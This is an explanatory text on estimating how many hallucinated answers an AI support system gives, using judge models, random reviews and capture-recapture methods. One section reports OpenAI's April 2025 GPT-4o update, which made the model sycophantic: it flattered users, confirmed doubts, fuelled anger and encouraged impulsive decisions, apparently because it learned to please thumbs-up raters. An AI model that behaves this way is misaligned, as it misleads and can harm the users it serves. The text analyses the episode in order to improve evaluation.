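Before the team reports a problem, a second reviewer should check the six answers against the help pages as they stood at the time. The team should also find out whether a new or stricter reviewer joined that week. If the errors are real, the random sample deserves more trust than the three signals that showed no problem, because it can include answers in which nobody has noticed an error. The reviewers should then look for what the six answers have in common. If four of them concern the same product,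 for example, the judge may be receiving only the first half of a long help page. The team can fix that and rerun the judge on all the answers about that product.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against people's impressions when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

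Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during internal testing, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

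OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial measured success partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please raters would do well in both training and the trial, so agreement between the two was poor evidence that the model was good.

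Lambert argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that researchers naturally trust measurements over gut feelings, and easily forget how much they aren't measuring. But he also points out that slightly odd models are common, and that it is hard to work out what is odd about them. OpenAI's account covers one release in which the testers' unease was justified, so it doesn't show how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

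It is reasonable to delay the release until someone has turned such unease into a testable question. At the support company, an uneasy tester could save ten answers that seemed wrong and describe what they have in common. Reviewers could then look for that shared problem in a random sample of answers from the old and new versions, without knowing which version produced each answer.

OpenAI promised to let concerns like these block a launch even when user trials look good. It also added hallucination to the problems that can block a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress. The fault in this update was sycophancy, so the episode can help readers decide how to weigh conflicting signals, but it gives no evidence about GPT-4o's hallucination rate.

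### Estimating unseen errors from overlap

If two methods find many of the same errors, it is tempting to conclude that few remain. Ecologists use this idea to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later make a second catch. If 80% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 80% of the population. With *n*₁ animals in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the estimated total is

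*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The method is called capture-recapture. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating the defects each inspector finds as one catch, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026).

At the support company, the judge catches 3,200 hallucinated answers a week and customers correctly report 120. If 96 answers are on both lists, the estimated total is 3,200 × 120 / 96 = 4,000, which matches the true total. The two lists contain 3,224 different answers, so the judge and the customers both miss the other 776.

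This works only if customers are as likely to report an error that the judge missed as one that it caught. Customers and the judge are probably both better at spotting obvious errors, which would make their lists overlap more. If the lists share 114 answers instead of 96, the estimated total falls to about 3,370. The two lists contain 3,206 different answers, so the team would think only about 160 errors remain unseen, when the real number is 794. The usual interval, which allows for chance in the overlap, runs from about 3,280 to 3,570 and excludes the true total of 4,000.

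The estimate can also be too high. If many reports concern outdated help pages, which the judge treats as correct, the lists might share only 60 answers, and the estimate would be 6,400.

Disease registers have the same weakness. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it elsewhere, so a case in one source is likely to be in the other, and the estimated total will be too low. The review recommends at least three sources, because it takes a third to assess whether the other two are independent. The support team could use typed corrections as its third source, but customers can only correct errors they notice, so all three sources could easily miss a convincing error. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*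 cites a warning that researchers can't directly test whether sources are independent or whether every case is equally easy to find.

False alarms are a separate problem because they inflate the estimate. If the team used all 8,000 of the judge's flags instead of the 3,200 correct ones, the formula would give 8,000 × 120 / 96 = 10,000. That is 2.5 times the true total (1/0.4), because only 40% of the flags are correct. Takamatsu and colleagues demonstrate the same inflation with a text search for where parts of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis are used. About 82% of the search's matches were correct, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number (1/0.82). Errors in genetic identification also inflate wildlife estimates, by creating "ghost" animals that nobody ever catches again.

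The support team would need more than 1,300 hours to review all 8,000 flags. It could instead estimate how many are correct from the 80 it has reviewed, but that adds uncertainty. With 32 of those 80 correct, the judge might have caught anywhere from about 2,400 to 4,100 hallucinations.

Doerfler and colleagues avoid having to assume that the two lists are independent by making one of them a random sample. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) explains that researchers can draw this sample at the end of the period, as long as they ignore who is already on the other list. A random sample is as likely to include a subtle error as an obvious one. In the earlier sample of 400 answers, reviewers found 16 hallucinated answers, of which the judge had flagged 13. The estimate is 3,200 × 16 / 13, or about 3,940.

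This is the same as dividing the number of errors the judge caught by its measured sensitivity. With only 16 errors in the sample, the total could be from about 3,400 to 5,600, a much wider range than the one from the overlap with complaints. Reviewers can also miss errors, but Doerfler and colleagues assume every label is correct. Complaints still help show why the judge fails. In the first example, customers reported 24 hallucinations the judge had passed, and a reviewer could read all 24 in about four hours.
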